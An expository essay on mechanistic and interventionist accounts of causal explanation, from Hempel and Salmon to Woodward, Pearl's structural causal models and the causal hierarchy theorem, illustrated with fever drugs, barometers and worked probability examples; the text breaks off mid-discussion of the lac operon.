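# Mechanisms and interventions in causal explanation, from the sciences to neural networks

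## What are the two ways of supporting a causal claim?

A causal claim states that one thing brings about or changes another, for example that a drug lowers a fever or that a rise in interest rates slows an economy. People support such claims in two main ways. One is to describe the parts of a system and the rules they follow, so that a reader can trace the path from cause to effect. The other is to compare what happens when they watch the system with what happens when they change it. Philosophers of science discuss the first in terms of mechanisms and the second in terms of manipulation or intervention.

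Most sciences use both kinds of support, in varying proportions. A pharmacologist may spend years on how a molecule binds to an enzyme, while a statistician judging the same drug may look only at how many patients recovered. Both kinds also matter in the study of artificial neural networks, the programs behind AI systems. Researchers can read and change every number inside a network and still not know why it gives the answers it does.

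### A drug that lowers a fever

Ibuprofen is a common remedy for fever, and the claim that it works can be supported in two different ways. One is to trace events inside the body. *New Insights into the Role of Glutathione in the Mechanism of Fever* describes the currently accepted chain, which is not yet fully understood. Substances from a microbe bind to receptors on the body's cells, which then make signalling proteins called cytokines. Cytokines trigger the release of arachidonic acid, a fatty acid, from cell membranes. The enzyme COX-2 converts this acid into an intermediate product, which a second enzyme turns into prostaglandin E2, the final chemical messenger of the fever. Prostaglandin E2 then acts on temperature-sensing neurons in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain. *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response* (Blomqvist,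 2024) describes new evidence that it also acts on neurons in the brainstem.

Ibuprofen breaks this chain at the enzyme. It competes with arachidonic acid for the active site, the pocket where the enzyme's reaction takes place, according to *Effects of prophylactic ibuprofen and paracetamol administration on the immunogenicity and reactogenicity*. With the pocket occupied, the body makes less prostaglandin and the temperature falls. The last step is the least settled. *Antipyretic Use in Noncritically Ill Patients With Fever* describes fever as a change in the hypothalamus's set point, like turning up a thermostat. *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors* objects that the body has no single temperature and that several independent control loops may regulate it.

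An account like this describes a mechanism, which consists of the parts of a system, their activities and their organisation. Together these produce the behaviour in question. Here the parts include the enzyme, the messenger and the neurons, the activities include converting and binding, and the organisation is the order and location of the steps. Each step also involves a rule stating how the states of some parts determine the state of another. A rough example is "the less active the enzyme, the less prostaglandin".

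The other way to support the claim is to compare patients who get the drug with patients who don't, without examining the enzyme it acts on. In *A multi-center, randomized, double-blind, parallel, placebo-controlled trial*, Morris, Promes and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned feverish hospital patients to intravenous ibuprofen or a placebo, which contained no active drug. They then compared the share of each group whose temperature was below 101.0°F (about 38.3°C) four hours after a single dose.

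A placebo group helps researchers separate a drug's effect from changes that would have happened without it. The review *Nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs in acute viral respiratory tract infections* includes two studies of children that lacked one. After ibuprofen, temperatures fell by 1.38°C in the study by Kim and colleagues and by 0.9°C in the study by Yoon and colleagues. But both studies compared ibuprofen with dexibuprofen, a close chemical relative, so every child received an active drug. Fevers also come down by themselves, and these comparisons cannot show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

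A nurse who charts temperatures without altering anyone's treatment is making an observation, because the data come from a system left to run as it normally does. A trial involves an intervention, which sets one variable from outside and leaves the other rules of the system unchanged. A variable is any feature that can take different values, such as whether a patient received ibuprofen. Setting a variable X to the value x is usually written do(X=x). If the temperatures under do(drug = yes) differ from those under do(drug = no), the drug makes a difference. This relation, in which changing the cause would change the effect or its probability, is called difference-making.

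We can have either answer without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery while leaving its "mechanism of action" unknown. Conversely, someone who knew only the chemistry could not be sure that an ordinary dose blocks enough of the enzyme to matter.

### Why watching is not enough

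Suppose someone skips the trial and measures the temperature of everybody in a town in winter. People who have taken ibuprofen that day will probably be warmer, on average, than people who have not, because infection both raises temperature and leads people to take ibuprofen. Infection is a common cause, a third factor that affects both of the things being compared. A common cause can make two things vary together when neither affects the other. It can also hide a real effect, as it does here by hiding that ibuprofen lowers fever.

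The standard example in the literature is cleaner. Low atmospheric pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms. Some invented numbers show the size of the trap. Let pressure be low on 30% of days, with a storm on 80% of those days and on 10% of the rest, and let the barometer read low exactly when pressure is low. Over the whole year the chance of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. On days when an observer sees a low reading it is 0.8. Now let someone open the case and push the needle down on days picked by lottery. The chance of a storm on those days is 0.31, the same as on any other day. In symbols,

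P(storm | barometer low) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(barometer low)) = 0.31,

where P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B. Pushing the needle cuts its tie to the pressure, and the correlation goes with it. No quantity of weather records removes the gap between the two numbers. What removes it is an intervention, or else prior knowledge of what drives what.

### Explanation from laws

The modern philosophical debate grew out of a more general question about what makes something a scientific explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed what philosophers call the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "having to do with laws"). On this model, an explanation is an argument in which a description of the event follows logically from premises stating general laws and particular conditions.

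Hempel and Oppenheim's opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops, because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, leaving more room inside. It then rises, because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. Both movements follow from the laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer. Hempel and Oppenheim also said that the derivation must depend on the laws, and that the premises must be true and testable. They concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event is already known.

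For about ten years hardly anyone objected in print. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher who played a leading part in the later debate, dates the change to 1958 in his history *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. One critic, Michael Scriven, noticed that people often explain one fact by another without citing a law. For example, someone might say that a radiator burst because the car stood outside without antifreeze on a freezing night. Hempel held that such an explanation relies on a law that goes unstated because everyone knows it.

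That reply has some force, but it does not help with derivations that meet all the conditions and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* collects several. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics. One can equally derive the height of the pole from the shadow, the angle and the same laws, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. In an example of Salmon's, no man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not the reason he does not become pregnant. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds the barometer, which helps to predict a storm but does not help to explain it. An obvious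 diagnosis is that the premises in these cases do not name causes. Hempel could not simply add "cause" to the model, because he hoped to explain causation itself in terms of laws and regularities.

### From Salmon to the new mechanists

Salmon's first repair, in 1971, was statistical. He proposed that a factor C helps to explain an outcome B within a group A only if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). This handles the case of Mr Jones, since among men the pills leave the chance of pregnancy at zero. It fails because a common cause and a causal chain can produce the same statistical pattern. Air pressure drives both barometer readings and storms, so the two vary together, but the link between them vanishes among days of equal pressure. The same would be true if barometers controlled the pressure and the pressure brought the storms.

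By 1984 Salmon had turned from statistics to physical connection. His causal-mechanical model explains an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark. For example, a baseball scuffed in flight arrives scuffed. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a distortion made at one point disappears as the shadow moves on. An interaction is a meeting of two processes that alters both, such as a collision.

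The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock showed in 1995 that this model does not separate relevant properties from irrelevant ones. A struck billiard ball carries momentum to the next ball, and it may also carry a smudge of chalk. Both count as marks, and the model gives no grounds for saying that the momentum matters to where the balls go and the chalk does not. Similarly, Mr Jones's pills dissolve, enter his blood and break down there through causal processes, without affecting the outcome. Salmon, who had tried each kind of support by itself, conceded the point in 1997 and now held that neither statistical relevance nor connecting processes explain anything without the other. He did not work out how to combine them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the combination would always single out one causal story.

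Meanwhile, a group of philosophers, many with ties to Chicago or Pittsburgh, had begun working from biology instead of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces this "new mechanism" through William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book and Stuart Glennan's 1996 work to Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). That article gave the movement its best-known definition, on which a mechanism consists of entities and activities whose organisation makes them "productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one. Later writers have mostly adopted a looser definition that omits "regular", to include mechanisms that work only once.

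The emphasis on activities breaks with Hempel. Machamer and colleagues argue that universal laws are scarce in molecular biology and neurobiology, and that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, yet biologists explain things all the time. If a biologist draws a mechanism as A → B → C, the explanation lies in the arrows, and an arrow for which nobody can name an activity marks a gap. Similarly, they say that penicillin's activity, rather than penicillin as such, cures pneumonia. But they also remark that nobody knows that aspirin has the capacity to relieve a headache without knowing that it does relieve headaches, so in that case knowledge of the effect has to come first.

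### Causes as handles

The second tradition starts from the idea that a cause is something one can use to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces this tradition from R. G. Collingwood in 1940 through Douglas Gasking and Georg Henrik von Wright to Peter Menzies and Huw Price. In 1993, Menzies and Price defined a cause as an effective means by which a free agent could bring about the effect.

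This definition ties causation closely to people, which makes it hard to apply to earthquakes or the early universe. It also counts some things as causes that are not. Suppose an experimenter reads the atmospheric pressure each morning and freely chooses to set a barometer needle to match. The needle's position will still predict storms. Or suppose a doctor freely gives out a useless drug, and patients recover because they expect to. In both cases the action is free and the correlation survives, although the supposed cause does not produce the effect.

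What the tradition needed was an account of the right kind of change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied one in terms of equations: to intervene on a variable is to strike out the rule that normally sets it, put a fixed value in its place and leave every other rule untouched. The philosopher James Woodward, in 2003, instead listed conditions on whatever does the changing. In plain words, for a test of whether ibuprofen lowers temperature, they are:

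1. The intervention alone settles who gets the drug. Patients who bring their own ibuprofen from home spoil this.
2. The intervention does not affect temperature by any route that bypasses the drug. The placebo and the blinding protect this condition, because both groups then have the same expectations and the same care.
3. Nothing that affects temperature by another route also causes the intervention. A doctor who picked the mildest cases for treatment would violate this, and random assignment prevents it.
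4. The intervention leaves all other causes of temperature as they were, except those on the path from the drug to the temperature. Nurses must not also cool the treated patients with fans. A drop in prostaglandin is allowed, since it lies on the path.

On this reading, a good trial is designed to meet each of Woodward's conditions. None of them requires a human to intervene, so a natural event that met all four would serve just as well. However, all four are stated in causal terms, so they cannot define causation without already relying on it. Philosophers still dispute whether mechanism or intervention is the more basic notion.

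### How rules and results fit together

The two kinds of support depend on each other, because rules imply results that experiments can then check. If the fever chain is right, breaking it at an early link should prevent the fever, and stimulating the receptors at the end should produce one without any infection. *New Insights into the Role of Glutathione in the Mechanism of Fever* reports that mice without a working gene for NF-κB, a protein that switches on the production of cytokines, do not develop fever when researchers inject them with a bacterial substance that normally causes it. A normal fever in these mice would have been evidence against that link. *Microbial and Host Metabolites at the Backstage of Fever* describes experiments at the end of the chain, in which researchers caused fever by injecting a substance that activates one of the prostaglandin receptors into the hypothalamus.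 A substance that blocks the receptor weakened the response to prostaglandin E2 itself.

Rules and experimental results are dual only in a loose sense. In mathematics, each of two dual descriptions can usually be derived from the other. Here, a complete set of rules determines the outcome of every experiment on the system, and structural causal models (sets of variables with one rule for each) make this exact. But the rules usually can't be derived from the outcomes, because more than one set of rules fits them.

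Paracetamol, the other common fever drug, does not compete with arachidonic acid for the enzyme's active site as ibuprofen does, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Ulukol and colleagues, whose study appears in *Nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs in acute viral respiratory tract infections*, found no statistically significant difference between the two drugs in controlling children's fevers, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. A child's temperature after treatment would not show which drug the child had taken. Timing helps a little, since Hay and colleagues found that ibuprofen began to act about 28 minutes sooner. But slower absorption could explain the delay as easily as a different target in the body, and telling which would take another experiment.

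## What do rules say about experiments, and experiments about rules?

Someone who has written down all the rules of a system can work out the result of an experiment on it without performing the experiment. The standard format for these rules is a structural causal model. It begins with outside influences, which the modeller takes as given, such as whether a patient was born with resistance to a disease. It then lists the variables the modeller wants to explain, each with a rule that sets its value from other variables and outside influences. Lastly, a probability distribution gives the chance of every combination of outside influences. The rules involve no chance, so the outside influences determine every other variable, and the probabilities express only our ignorance of those influences.

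### Three kinds of answer from one set of rules

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through an invented example about a drug. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Three rules cover the rest of the story:

- Blood pressure: 95% of resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and nobody else does.
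- Treatment: doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the others.
- Survival: resistant patients always survive with the drug and survive 70% of the time without it. Patients without resistance always die with the drug and survive 30% of the time without it.

The percentages stand for further outside influences, which work like weighted coins that land separately for each patient.

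To calculate what an observer would see, we run the rules in order for each combination of outside influences, then add up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to the result in question. In this population, 29% of patients take the drug, and 21.5% take it and survive. The survival rate among the treated is therefore 0.215 / 0.29, or about 74%. Among the untreated it is about 32%, so the drug appears to save lives.

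To find the result of do(drug = yes), we replace the treatment rule with "everyone takes the drug" and run through the rules again. Only the resistant patients, who make up 25% of the population, survive. Under do(drug = no), survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40%. Fewer patients would therefore survive if everyone took the drug than if no one did. The drug looked beneficial in the records because doctors gave it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom were resistant.

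The third kind of answer concerns a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in this same case had something been different. Suppose we want to know whether the drug would have saved a patient who went without it and died. We first keep only the combinations of outside influences in which a patient goes untreated and dies, which make up 48.3% of the total. Then we replace the treatment rule with "takes the drug" and run the rules again on those combinations. Only the resistant patients among them, 1.05% of the total, now survive, so the probability that the drug would have saved the patient is 0.0105 / 0.483, or about 2%. For untreated patients who lived, the same method gives an 11% chance of surviving with the drug. The drug would have killed about nine in ten of them, so on these numbers the doctors were right to withhold it.

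Judea Pearl calls these three levels the "ladder of causation" and links them to seeing, doing and imagining. For a headache, the matching questions are how often people who take aspirin recover, how often people would recover if we gave them aspirin, and whether the aspirin cured this particular headache.

We can run through the rules in order only if they do not form a loop. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, examine what happens when they do. For example, two variables that can each be 0 or 1 might follow the rules X := Y and Y := X, where := means that the right-hand side sets the left. Both variables could be 0 or both could be 1, and the rules do not determine which. If we change one rule to X := 1 − Y, no pair of values satisfies both rules. An intervention can also turn a model with one solution into a model with none.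 This matters for systems with feedback, such as the control of body temperature. So a complete set of rules fixes the result of every experiment only if the rules have exactly one solution both before and after the intervention, as they always do in models without loops.

### Changing one rule and keeping the rest

The calculation for do(drug = yes) changed the treatment rule and left the rules for blood pressure and survival alone. That step assumes modularity, also called autonomy. Under this assumption, each rule describes a separate part of the system, which keeps working the same way when someone changes another part. The idea came from economics. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and to Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who in 1960 spoke of "wiping out" an equation.

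Modularity separates a causal rule from a statistical summary. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that a structural model can look identical to a set of regression equations, which describe how variables are associated in a dataset. But the structural model also describes what happens when someone removes or replaces some of the equations. That is a much stronger claim, and data from the undisturbed system cannot confirm it.

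### Working backwards from results to rules

In practice researchers usually have results and want the rules. Some small examples show how this can fail even with unlimited data.

Let X and Y each be 0 or 1. In a copying model, X is a fair coin and Y := X. In a common-cause model, a hidden fair coin U sets both, so that X := U and Y := U. Either way an observer sees two zeros half the time and two ones the other half. But if we set X to 1, Y follows in the copying model and takes no notice in the common-cause model:

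P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1 in the copying model, and 0.5 in the common-cause model.

A lack of correlation can also mislead, because one variable can affect another even when the two are statistically independent. Bareinboim and colleagues give a model with two hidden fair coins, in which X is 1 only when the coins match. Y copies the first coin, except that Y is also 1 when X is 1 and the coins show 0 and 1, in that order. Without intervention, this exception never occurs, and X and Y are independent. Forcing X to 1 makes the exception possible and raises the chance that Y is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

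Experiments on X would expose both of these traps, but they have a blind spot of their own. Let X and a hidden U be independent fair coins. In a no-effect model, Y := U. In a betting model, Y := X XOR U, which means that Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they are the same. The four combinations of X and U are equally likely:

| X | U | Y, no-effect model | Y had X been switched, no-effect model | Y, betting model | Y had X been switched, betting model |
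|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both models, Y is 1 half the time, whether we only observe X, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Suppose that X and Y were both 1 in a particular case. In the no-effect model, U must have been 1, and Y would still have been 1 if we had set X to 0. In the betting model, U must have been 0, and setting X to 0 would have changed Y to 0.

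The name "betting model" comes from an example Wang and colleagues take from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. On average, guessing tails is no better than guessing heads, but this time it would have won you the $10,000. Similarly, a drug that saves half of all patients and kills the other half, who would have lived without it, gives the same trial results as a drug that does nothing.

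The same problem arises in less extreme cases. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial of different doses in which Alice receives a dose of 4 and scores 5 for health. By the paper's formula, the average score is about 7.8 at that dose and about 9.7 at a dose of 6. Two models predict the same trial results but give different scores for Alice had she received the higher dose. In one, people keep their rank whatever the dose, so she would have scored about 6.9. In the other, people who do worse than average on low doses do better than average on high ones, so she would have scored about 12.6.

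De Lara concludes that the counterfactual part of such a model is a choice that no data can refute, and cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 2000 called such claims "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to do without them. This position is hard to accept in full, since courts and doctors need to know whether a treatment harmed a particular person. It also holds only when the evidence is limited to trials of the dose. Knowledge of a mechanism can help to settle a question that those trials leave open. Suppose a laboratory finds that a gene variant determines whether the drug in the betting model saves or kills. U is then no longer hidden, and a trial that sorts patients by the variant will show opposite effects in the two groups.

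In the last example, two boxes each contain a switch, a relay and a lamp. In the first box, the switch closes the relay and the relay lights the lamp. In the second, the switch powers the relay and the lamp separately. In both, the relay is closed and the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on, so neither watching all three parts nor working the switch will tell the boxes apart. Telling them apart requires reaching inside and holding the relay open while the switch is on. The lamp then goes dark in the first box and stays lit in the second.

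Bongers and colleagues prove a general result that helps explain why outside tests fall short here. Under certain conditions, one can remove the inner variables from a structural causal model, treating that part as a black box, without changing the result of any intervention on the remaining variables. This is convenient for anyone interested only in the switches and lamps, but it also means that experiments on the outer parts may give no information about the steps in between.

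### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that gaps like these are normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that a higher level of the ladder almost never "collapses" to a lower one. Collapse means that every model that matches the true model at the lower level also matches it at the higher one. If interventions collapsed to observations, for instance, enough watching would reveal the result of every experiment.

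"Almost never" here means that the models with a collapse have measure zero in a space of models. For a fixed, finite list of variables with finitely many values, each model is a point in this space, and its coordinates are its counterfactual probabilities. Models that agree on all of these share a point. The points where a collapse occurs have no volume, just as a line drawn across a square has no area, so a model picked at random from any smooth distribution over the space has zero probability of having a collapse.

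Whatever the true model is, some other model matches all its observations but predicts a different result for some experiment. Experiments, in turn, generally don't settle every counterfactual, but there are exceptions, including the copying model. If experiments show that Y always takes whatever value we give to X, no hidden influence can make one case differ from another, so every counterfactual about the pair is settled too.

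A set of measure zero can still contain systems that people care about, because engineers do not pick their designs at random. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) notes that any fully deterministic model, with no variation in its outside influences, is an exception of this kind. For such a system, the result of an experiment is also the answer to the matching counterfactual.

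However, Ibeling and Icard also prove that if an assumption is strong enough to settle all counterfactuals from observations and experiments, no statistical test could verify it, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. This is roughly because any model in which such data settle all counterfactuals is very similar to others in which they don't, and these produce nearly the same data. Someone who is sure that a machine is deterministic must be relying on something besides its test results, such as knowledge of how it works.

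*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to simplified models of complicated systems. In general, a simplified model that matches the detailed one at a lower level of the ladder may still be wrong at a higher level.

None of this makes causal inference hopeless. It means that data from one level need help from assumptions before they can answer questions at the next, a point that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright put as "no causes in, no causes out". Often a little knowledge of the rules is enough. In the drug example, suppose we know only that doctors go by blood pressure and by nothing else that bears on survival. We can then sort the records by blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, everyone who took the drug survived. Among the others, only about 1.6% of those who took it did. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of the population, so the survival rate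 if everyone took the drug would be

0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25.

The full set of rules gave the same figure for do(drug = yes), but we have reached it without a trial and without knowing the survival rule. The answer depends on the assumption about the doctors. If they also noticed some other sign of resistance, the calculation would give a wrong number and nothing in the records would reveal the error.

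### Starting from outcomes instead of rules

Pearl derives the results of treatment from rules, whereas many statisticians start from the results. In the potential outcomes approach, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational data in 1974, each patient has two outcomes from the beginning. Y(1) is what would happen with the treatment, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. The effect on that patient is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody sees both outcomes, since a patient either gets the treatment or does not. Researchers therefore usually estimate the average effect instead, which a randomised trial allows them to do without any account of how the outcomes come about.

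In this notation, Y(0) and Y(1) are always opposite in the betting model and always equal in the no-effect model. A trial gives the share of ones among treated and untreated patients separately, but it never shows how the two outcomes pair up within a patient. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the whole ladder in these terms, moving from the distribution of each potential outcome by itself to their joint distribution.

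Wang and colleagues show how to translate between the two approaches. We get outcomes from rules by setting the treatment to 1 or 0 in the rule for Y and calculating the result. In the other direction, we treat each patient's full list of potential outcomes as an outside influence and write a rule that picks the entry matching the treatment. This kind of rule is correct but doesn't describe a mechanism. If it makes sense to intervene on every variable in the model, the two approaches are mathematically equivalent and give the same effect for every treatment.

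Researchers who use potential outcomes and those who use structural models differ in what else they are willing to assume. Those who use potential outcomes want the treatment clearly defined before they discuss its effect. "The effect of obesity on heart disease" is a standard example of a badly defined question, because people can lose weight in many ways and these may affect the heart differently. Users of structural models often assume that the outside influences on different variables are independent of one another.

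Wang and colleagues count the restrictions imposed by assuming independent outside influences. With one background trait, one treatment and one outcome, each with two values, a complete description of all the potential outcomes has 127 free numbers. Assuming only that no unmeasured factor distorts the comparison between treated and untreated patients reduces this to 123, and that weaker assumption is enough to calculate the average effect. Assuming independent outside influences leaves only 19. Most of the 104 additional restrictions relate what a person would do in one imagined situation to what would happen to the same person in another, and even a randomised trial cannot test these.

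The additional assumptions make it possible to answer questions about the path an effect takes. With them one can calculate, for example, how much a fever drug would lower temperature if each patient's prostaglandin stayed at the level it would have had without the drug. For finding out whether the drug works on average, the approach without these assumptions is safer, since it gives the same answer while assuming less.

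### Laws for the whole and rules for the parts

Newton's laws, together with the state of the universe at one moment, give its state at any other moment. In 1913 the philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out that such formulas do not mention causes, and concluded that exact science could do without them. Cartwright replied in 1979 that people need causal knowledge to decide how to act. The philosopher Jenann Ismael goes further in *Causal Content and Global Laws*, arguing that laws for a whole system derive from what she calls rules for mechanisms. These rules describe how each component behaves when we separate it from the rest and vary its inputs freely.

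Ismael begins by arguing that the laws for a whole system can leave open what causes what within it. Suppose the law for some system implies that a quantity A is always k times another quantity B, and that a later quantity C depends on them. A may cause C, or B may, or all three may be effects of something earlier. To find out, we would have to change A while holding B fixed, but the law allows no such state, so it doesn't determine which is true. Ismael compares this to a washing machine. A single equation could predict the machine's final state from its initial state, but it would be no use to someone trying to repair the machine. A repairer needs a diagram of the parts and an idea of what each would do if separated from the others. Different arrangements of parts can produce the same overall behaviour, so the equation does not determine the diagram.

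Ismael considers an objection to this. The laws of physics also allow other universes, with the same components arranged differently, and in some of these A and B do vary separately. If we count all the permitted arrangements, the laws for the whole contain the missing information. She answers that we know which arrangements are possible only because we already know how the components behave. We learn this in laboratories by isolating small systems and acting on them, whereas nobody can experiment on the universe as a whole.

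This reply is convincing about how people come to know the laws, but less so about what the laws depend on, because Ismael concedes that a complete enough set of global laws would contain the same information as the rules for components. The reply also relies on the principle that components can combine freely, and she acknowledges that philosophers dispute this. Her case is strongest for systems that people can take apart, which include most systems outside fundamental physics.

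### When changing one rule changes another

Ismael's rules for mechanisms and Pearl's do(X=x) both presuppose modularity. Lange and Kording (2025) remark in *Causality in the human niche* that structural models in general are powerful tools as long as the world fits their assumptions. Cartwright has objected that modularity often fails, and Wang and colleagues describe how it can fail in medicine. Giving a treatment may change how patients behave or how they report their symptoms. For example, people who receive a painkiller from a doctor in a trial may report less pain than people who took the same pill at home, because they expect more from it. The rule that connects the pill to reported pain then depends on who decided that the patient should take it. Replacing the treatment rule therefore also changes the outcome rule, and the model's prediction for do(pill = yes) is wrong.

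A defender of modularity can reply that the model leaves out a variable, the patient's expectation of relief. If we add that variable and give it its own rule, the rule that determines reported pain from the pill and the expectation may well be the same in the trial and at home.

The reply succeeds in cases like this one, where researchers can name the missing variable and change it separately. Without that requirement, the reply would be empty, because a defender could blame any failure on an undiscovered variable. Modularity is therefore best treated as a claim about a particular model of a particular system, and experiments on that system can count against it.

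## Can mechanisms be reduced to interventions, or the reverse?

If mechanisms reduced to interventions, a complete list of what would change under each intervention would fully describe a mechanism. If interventions reduced to mechanisms, every claim about the result of an intervention would really be a claim about parts and what they do. Philosophers have tried both reductions, and some think neither is needed.

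### Parts that one can change separately

Modularity, the assumption that one rule can change while the rest stay the same, is at the centre of the first attempt. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, illustrates it with a block sliding down a ramp. Gravity pulls the block along the slope with a force of mg sin φ, where m is the block's mass, g is the acceleration of a falling body and φ is the angle of the slope. Friction resists with a force of μN. Here N is the force pressing the block and the ramp together, which equals mg cos φ, and μ depends on the two surfaces. Subtracting friction from gravity and dividing by m gives the block's acceleration:

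a = g sin φ − μg cos φ.

Woodward considers the friction rule causal because it is invariant under some interventions. If someone presses down on the block, which raises N, friction still equals μN, at least roughly. By contrast, the correlation between barometer readings and storms fails if someone moves the needle. Woodward avoids calling the friction rule a law because philosophers usually expect laws to hold widely and without exceptions. The friction rule fails if N becomes very large, and a little grease on the ramp changes μ.

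We can then use modularity to identify the parts. Greasing the ramp changes the friction rule but not the pull of gravity. Moving the ramp to a place with weaker gravity changes the pull, and so changes N, but friction still equals μN. Gravity and friction are therefore separate components. If every change to one supposed component also changed the rule for another, we would have divided the system in the wrong places.

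Woodward concludes that a model describes a mechanism only if it meets four conditions. It must name an organised set of parts. The rule for each part must be invariant under some interventions, and it must be possible to change each rule without changing the others. The model must also show how the overall result depends on the parts and their inputs. Psychologists often draw the mind as boxes joined by arrows, but Woodward doubts that many of these diagrams describe real mechanisms, because there is rarely convincing evidence that one box could change without the others.

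If we read this as a full reduction, the word "organised" is the weak point, because where the parts are and when they act are not facts about interventions. Woodward (2011), in *Mechanisms revisited*, argues that information about difference-making, arranged in space and time, captures part of the appeal of a more mechanical picture. That seems right, but the arrangement is then an addition to the list of interventions and their results.

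### A mechanism between cause and effect

In *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, Glennan (1996) instead proposes that two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them. For example, flipping a switch causes a lamp to light because wiring connects the switch to the lamp.

Explaining causation in terms of mechanisms risks circularity, because a mechanism consists of parts that interact, and interaction is already a causal notion. Glennan first described these interactions in terms of "direct causal laws" and later used Woodward's invariant rules, so one could object that the rules, rather than the mechanisms, account for causation. Glennan (2010) replies in *Mechanisms* that an interaction at one level has a mechanism at the level below. For example, one neuron excites another across a synapse through a mechanism involving vesicles, neurotransmitters and ion channels, which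 are themselves made of interacting parts.

This avoids the circle, because the activities at each level differ from those at the level below. But it starts a regress, which must either continue forever or stop at interactions that have no mechanism. Glennan gives the example of two particles in a Newtonian world that attract each other by gravity, with nothing in between to explain the attraction. An interventionist can still say what it means for one particle to affect the other, namely that moving the first would change the motion of the second.

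Glennan has answered this in several ways. In 1996 he argued that his account of everything above fundamental physics does not depend on an account of causation within fundamental physics. In 2010 he suggested that our best reason to regard a basic rule as causal is that it belongs to the simplest and most powerful description of all the facts, though he does not claim that this makes the rule causal. In his 2017 book, *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, he turns to quantum physics, which does not divide the world neatly into separate interacting objects. He appeals to decoherence, a process through which approximately ordinary objects emerge from quantum effects. In a 2018 review of the book, Craver leaves it to philosophers of physics to judge whether this works.

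None of these answers completes the reduction. If gravity is a cause without a mechanism, then causation cannot consist in connection by a mechanism. If there is no causation at the fundamental level, Glennan has to explain how mechanisms made of non-causal components can be causal.

Glennan does raise a good question for Woodward, however. Suppose I flip a switch at noon and a lamp lights. What makes it true that the lamp would have stayed dark if I had left the switch alone? Flipping the switch at other times gives evidence for this claim, but those other occasions can hardly make it true of noon. The philosopher Stathis Psillos proposed that laws of nature make it true. On the theory he favours, though, laws summarise everything that ever happens, so a fact about one lamp would depend on events all over the universe. Glennan's answer is the wiring, which is there at noon and also explains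 when the claim would fail, such as when a wire is cut.

Craver, though a mechanist himself, is not convinced. A claim about making a difference compares what happened with some alternative, and the actual mechanism doesn't determine which alternative to use. Tracing a mechanism also doesn't show which of its features matter. Glennan suggests abstracting from the mechanism until only the relevant properties remain, but one could just as easily abstract until only irrelevant ones remain. The chalk on Salmon's billiard ball raised the same problem, and the natural way to solve it is to ask what would happen without the chalk.

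### Pushing, binding and blocking

Machamer, Darden and Craver declined to look for a general theory of causation. They thought it would add little, because verbs such as "push", "attract" and "bind" already describe ways of producing a change. The idea goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an effect comes out of its cause in the particular case, and that whether similar causes always have similar effects is a separate question. Machamer and James Bogen later argued that we can understand production in terms of activities, such as pushing and binding, without asking what would have happened otherwise.

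Glennan agrees that production is a fact about the particular case but objects that calling it an "activity" does not explain what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that general theories of causation now flourish in computer science and statistics, where people find them illuminating. For example, the calculation for do(X=x) is the same whether X describes a drug or a barometer needle.

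Woodward's objection comes from François Jacob and Jacques Monod's work on the *lac* operon. The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting the sugar lactose only when lactose is present. Without lactose, a repressor protein binds to the DNA and keeps the cell from reading the genes for these enzymes. When lactose arrives, some of it turns into a related sugar, allolactose, which binds to the repressor and disables it, so the cell can read the genes.

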